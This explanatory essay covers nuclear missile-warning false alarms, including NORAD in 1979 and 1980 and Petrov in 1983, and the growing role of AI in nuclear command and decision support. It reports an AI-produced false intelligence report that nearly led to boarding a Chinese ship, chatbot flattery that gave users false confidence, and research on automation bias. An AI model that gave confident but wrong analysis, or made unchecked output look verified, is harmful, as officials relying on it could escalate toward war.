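Odom's doubts about the warning system were soon tested. In the version in Gates's memoirs, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and the targets, and to check that the bombers were taking off. Odom rang back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time and said that other warning systems were reporting no launches.

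The missiles came from test software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation had somehow got onto the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses warnings, and from there onto screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but according to the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated".

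The alarm ended because people checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of error almost from the start. If so, Brzezinski did not learn of their doubt in time, since Gates describes him as convinced that the United States had to hit back.

The second case began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), traced the fault to a failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and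 the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Officers at all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it happened again, and the bomber crews went back to their aircraft.

Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts from other causes, but assured him that "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Hart and Goldwater largely agreed, since people had corrected the machines' errors. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, studied the same events and reached the opposite conclusion. He saw the accidents as a normal product of a complicated system, and thought officials were blaming cheap chips and careless individuals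 to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of it badly. The same mistakes might have gone much further during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

The details mostly favour Sagan. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing and was refused for "lack of funds". In March 1980 its commander reported "stringent safeguards" against a repetition, and three more false alerts followed within three months. On 3 June the Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Brown could argue that NORAD had learned something, since it launched no fighters in June.

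His "no chance" also rests on very few cases. Between October 1979 and June 1980, four alarms were serious enough for a threat assessment conference, the stage before the call that brings in the president. The staff handled all four correctly. But even a staff that made a disastrous mistake in one out of ten such alarms would have about a two-in-three chance of handling four in a row without one.

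Both men's accounts depend on people having time to check the alarm against the sensors. Brown had supported the launch-under-attack option, but a president who used it would have less time for that check.

### How far to trust an alarm

Even a good warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a sensor gives one false alarm a year, as a White House analyst in 1969 thought the new warning satellite might. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the sensor never misses one. Over 1,000 years the president would receive 1,001 alarms, of which one would be real.

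A second sensor improves the odds, because it rejects most of the false alarms:

chance that the alarm is real = a ÷ (a + f × q)

Here a is the number of real attacks per year, f is the number of false alarms per year from the first sensor, and q is the chance that the second sensor confirms a false alarm. In the table, f is fixed at one a year, and all the figures are assumptions.

| Real attacks | Second sensor wrongly agrees | Chance that the alarm is real |
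|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | no second sensor | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 1 time in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 1 time in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 years (a severe crisis) | 1 time in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 years (a severe crisis) | 1 time in 100 | 91% |

With a very good second sensor, an alarm in peacetime is about as likely to be false as real. In the crisis rows, an alarm is more likely to be real, and a president would be right to take it more seriously when war is already likely. But those rows are based on the assumption that false alarms become no more common in a crisis, which is doubtful if forces on both sides are moving and testing equipment.

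The result also depends heavily on how independent the second sensor is. McDonnell Douglas's analysts called the chance of simultaneous false alarms from two systems that measure "entirely different phenomena" "infinitesimal". The 1979 false alarm did not strictly prove them wrong, because the satellites and radars never agreed on an attack. The false attack came from the computers that processed the data, and it appeared on all the main displays at once. Even when sensors are independent, the reports that reach a leader can contain the same error if they pass through the same computer.

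Hart and Goldwater report that the satellites and the coastal radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts. The radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles sent their data only to NORAD, so the other posts could not independently check NORAD's account of it. After the June alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's messages with the direct data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

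Waiting for a second report takes minutes, and radar may detect a glider when only a few minutes remain. Riding out the attack adds a further check, because faulty software cannot produce nuclear explosions. McDonnell Douglas's analysts similarly argued that a serious attack would have to hit bomber bases and command centres in its first few minutes, so explosions would confirm the warning before any Minuteman left its silo.

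## Does AI take time away, and would people overrule it?

Checking an alarm takes minutes that a president may not have. U.S. Air Force and Space Force officials think artificial intelligence could speed up decisions and help orders get through, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. They insist that a human will always be "in or at least on the loop". A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in.

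### What software could save

Agahi describes several ways software could shorten the assessment. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or something else, so that crews waste less time on false tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor. A similar check on the message equipment might have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, although the officers on duty recognised the error within minutes.

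The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, has sought software to combine satellite images, radar data and classified reports on space and missile threats. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed in September 2026. The results must reach the operator's screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and ideally within two. The software must show its reasoning and attach a confidence score. The call asks for a direct feed to automated command systems as well as displays for people, though it is not specifically about nuclear warning.

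Saving seconds on data processing will not help much if most of the delay lies elsewhere. In the glider attack that Fetter and colleagues worked out, a faster computer would still have to wait for a report from the Thule radar.

Software could also prepare the president's options while officers are still assessing the attack. But extra information takes time to absorb, and Agahi warns that more of it does not necessarily lead to better decisions. If a screen shows a 70% chance that an attack is real, someone has to explain to the president where that number came from.

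### Ninety seconds, seen from Beijing

Stanciuc does not explain how the two Chinese military researchers arrived at "90 seconds or less" as the time Washington might need to decide. Their starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes matches the usual flight times of submarine and land-based missiles, so they may have confused the time until impact with the time Washington takes to decide.

China has reason to worry even if the figure is wrong. It has about 620 nuclear warheads and relies on enough of them surviving an attack to retaliate. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the New York Times that Beijing believes AI will make their survival much harder.

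Suppose a truck carrying a Chinese missile parks for 30 minutes, an American satellite immediately spots it, and an American missile needs 15 minutes to reach it. If the Americans take 15 minutes to decide, their missile lands just as the truck is due to leave, but if they take 90 seconds, it lands more than 13 minutes earlier. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a faster decision in Washington could let the United States destroy Chinese missiles before they move.

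Before today's AI existed, the World Economic Forum (2018) published a warning that a surveillance system able to see everything might convince a country that it could lose its forces in a first strike. The country could react even if the system was imperfect or not in service. China might, for example, adopt launch on warning to save its missiles, and its leaders would then face the same deadline as an American president.

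Whether a government uses saved minutes to deliberate therefore depends on what it is trying to do. A president waiting to retaliate usually gains little by firing ten minutes before the deadline, and can use that time to check the warning again. A commander hunting mobile missiles, however, gains only by firing sooner. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi, raises the same question of whether better data and decision support reduce nuclear risk or merely speed up escalation.

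Conventional war offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, and Agahi writes that this made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Three senators later cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). But former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). On either account, nobody caught the mistake before the missile hit.

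AI could also create a short deadline even if no missile were launched. In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts considered what would happen if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation. They thought Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Faster missile tracking would help little, because the hard part would be finding out who ordered the operation, or whether anyone did.

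### How far AI has entered nuclear command

Most of this has yet to happen. In January 2025, nuclear command and control was the one area still off-limits to the American military's experiments with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025). Eighteen months later, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as protecting the command network from cyber attack.

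The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi reached an understanding that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, as Shanahan (2025) describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. Using AI in sensors and decision-support tools would not breach the understanding, because a human could still make the final decision even if software determined most of what that person knew about the attack.

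### Petrov's alarm

People who doubt that software should have this role often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad.

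Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red panel flashed the word "Start". The computer had compared the satellite's signal with the background noise and classified it as a missile launch from an American base. The system then reported four more launches. "For 15 seconds, we were in a state of shock," Petrov recalled in an interview quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013).

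Petrov had no power to launch anything. His job was to evaluate the satellite data and report an attack to his superiors, who would pass the warning up to the general secretary. He decided that the alarm was false. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, gives three reasons:

- Five missiles seemed far too few for an American first strike.
- Petrov did not entirely trust a system that had only recently entered service.
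- Ground-based radars were not confirming the launches.

The third reason is weaker than it sounds. The curve of the Earth hides distant objects from radar, so a warhead flying 8,000 km or more from the United States would come into view only around the middle of its journey, perhaps 12 to 15 minutes after launch, or somewhat sooner for radars on the Soviet Union's northern edge. In WGBH's version of the story, *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), Petrov decided after five minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. He could relax only later, once the supposed missiles should have landed.

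WGBH reports that until the end of his life he attributed his decision more to gut feeling than to logic, so his thinking was probably less tidy than the three reasons suggest. Accounts also differ on the important question of whether he told his superiors about the warning. WGBH says he recorded a system malfunction instead of reporting an attack, but in other versions he telephoned headquarters and gave his own judgment that the alarm was false.

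How close the world came to war is also uncertain. RFE/RL assumes that the Soviet leadership would have approved a counterstrike, but the leaders could have waited to see whether radar confirmed the attack, or doubted the warning for the same reasons as Petrov. His decision removed a serious danger, but a launch might not have followed even without it.

Opponents of automation conclude that a machine would have passed the alarm on. Petrov relied on his sense of how a nuclear war would start, which the satellite could not measure. Paul Scharre, who has since written with Depp, described the general problem to Breaking Defense by asking, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" He pointed out that self-driving cars still crash on highways even though they have abundant data to learn from. Engineers can train a program on missile tests and simulated attacks, but they have no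 data from a real nuclear missile attack.

But a flawed warning system had caused the alarm. Its satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's plume would stand out against dark space. That night, high clouds reflected sunlight toward one of the satellites, and the computer misclassified the glare as rockets. A second satellite in a different orbit would probably not have detected the same reflection, and a program that compared the two might have rejected the alarm before Petrov saw it.

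Petrov's best argument was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. A programmer could easily have written the same rule into software, but relying on it would be dangerous because a strike meant to kill the leadership might begin with only a handful of missiles. If such a strike had been under way, Petrov's doubt would have deprived Moscow of its warning.

The Soviet Union could not count on having Petrov on duty. He later told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. An officer who followed those orders would have reported an attack, so a safeguard that depends on who is on duty is weak. The case is equally good evidence for keeping people in the system, for better sensors, and for a policy that lets leaders wait until radar can confirm or rule out an attack.

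### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not report. It might lead a warning officer to report a false alarm as a real attack. People can also have unwarranted distrust of a machine and reject good advice because of its source, which might lead an officer to dismiss a real attack.

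In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people trust AI too much or too little, using a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice that they believed came from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public and faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

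An older experiment tested airline pilots, whose job is closer to a warning crew's. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put 25 pilots in a flight simulator and showed them a false engine-fire message that the other instruments contradicted. Nearly all shut the engine down. Pilots also tended to remember signs of a fire that had never appeared. Those who felt personally accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots that they would have to answer for their decisions did not produce the same improvement.

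Adding a second person may not help much either. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a machine when it was wrong or to miss a problem it had failed to detect. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the machine's mistakes, but no less likely to miss problems it hadn't detected.

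Recent research on chatbots suggests the same. Defense One (2026) describes a January study by Wharton business school researchers, who found that people using large language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' flattery gave people false confidence in what they already believed. In a crisis, an official who already suspects an attack could become falsely confident of it after asking a chatbot.

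None of these experiments tested nuclear warning crews, who might overrule a machine more or less often than the people tested. A pilot can shut down one engine and land safely on another, so obeying a doubtful fire warning is often sensible. Warning officers know that a missile launch is irreversible, and their procedures require a second sensor. The crews of 1979 and 1980 rejected their false alarms. The 1980 errors were easy to spot because the numbers of missiles were random and the screens disagreed. The 1979 alarm put the same realistic attack on all the main displays, and crews rejected it because the satellites and radars showed nothing. If an AI system also interpreted the sensor data, it could produce an error that looks just as consistent and comes with a plausible explanation, and crews might have no separate readings to check it against.

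AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes a more relaxed view of political leaders, arguing that they are too sure of themselves to follow a machine against their own judgment in the most important decision of their lives. A president who asked a chatbot whether to launch would indeed very likely feel free to ignore the answer. But a president can overrule a machine only after learning that it is the source of the information, and software that filters radar tracks or drafts a briefing runs long before the president decides. The moderator of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* on AI in nuclear command said in her introduction that AI will influence nuclear decisions whether or not the decision-makers realise it.

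### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American officers nearly acted on a false intelligence report without knowing that AI had made the error (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, September 2026). The report, which had circulated across the armed forces, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship, according to four people familiar with the episode.

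Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account that planes were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, and discovered that a special operations analyst had produced it with AI. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting, but it would have been a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers.

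The analyst used AI twice, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst first gave intelligence related to the ship's manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command responded to its questions.

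This was intelligence analysis, not missile warning. No satellite or radar had reported an attack, and no president was waiting to decide on retaliation. The officials had time to go back to the underlying intelligence, and a warning crew might not have that time. But a crew would have independent sensors to check the claim against, whereas CNN found no single standard across the American military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI output.

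Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike, and to find out whether there had been other failures the public had not heard about. In their letter, quoted by IANS, they also asked for safeguards to keep AI-generated errors out of intelligence reports, especially those that might lead to action against "a nuclear-armed adversary".
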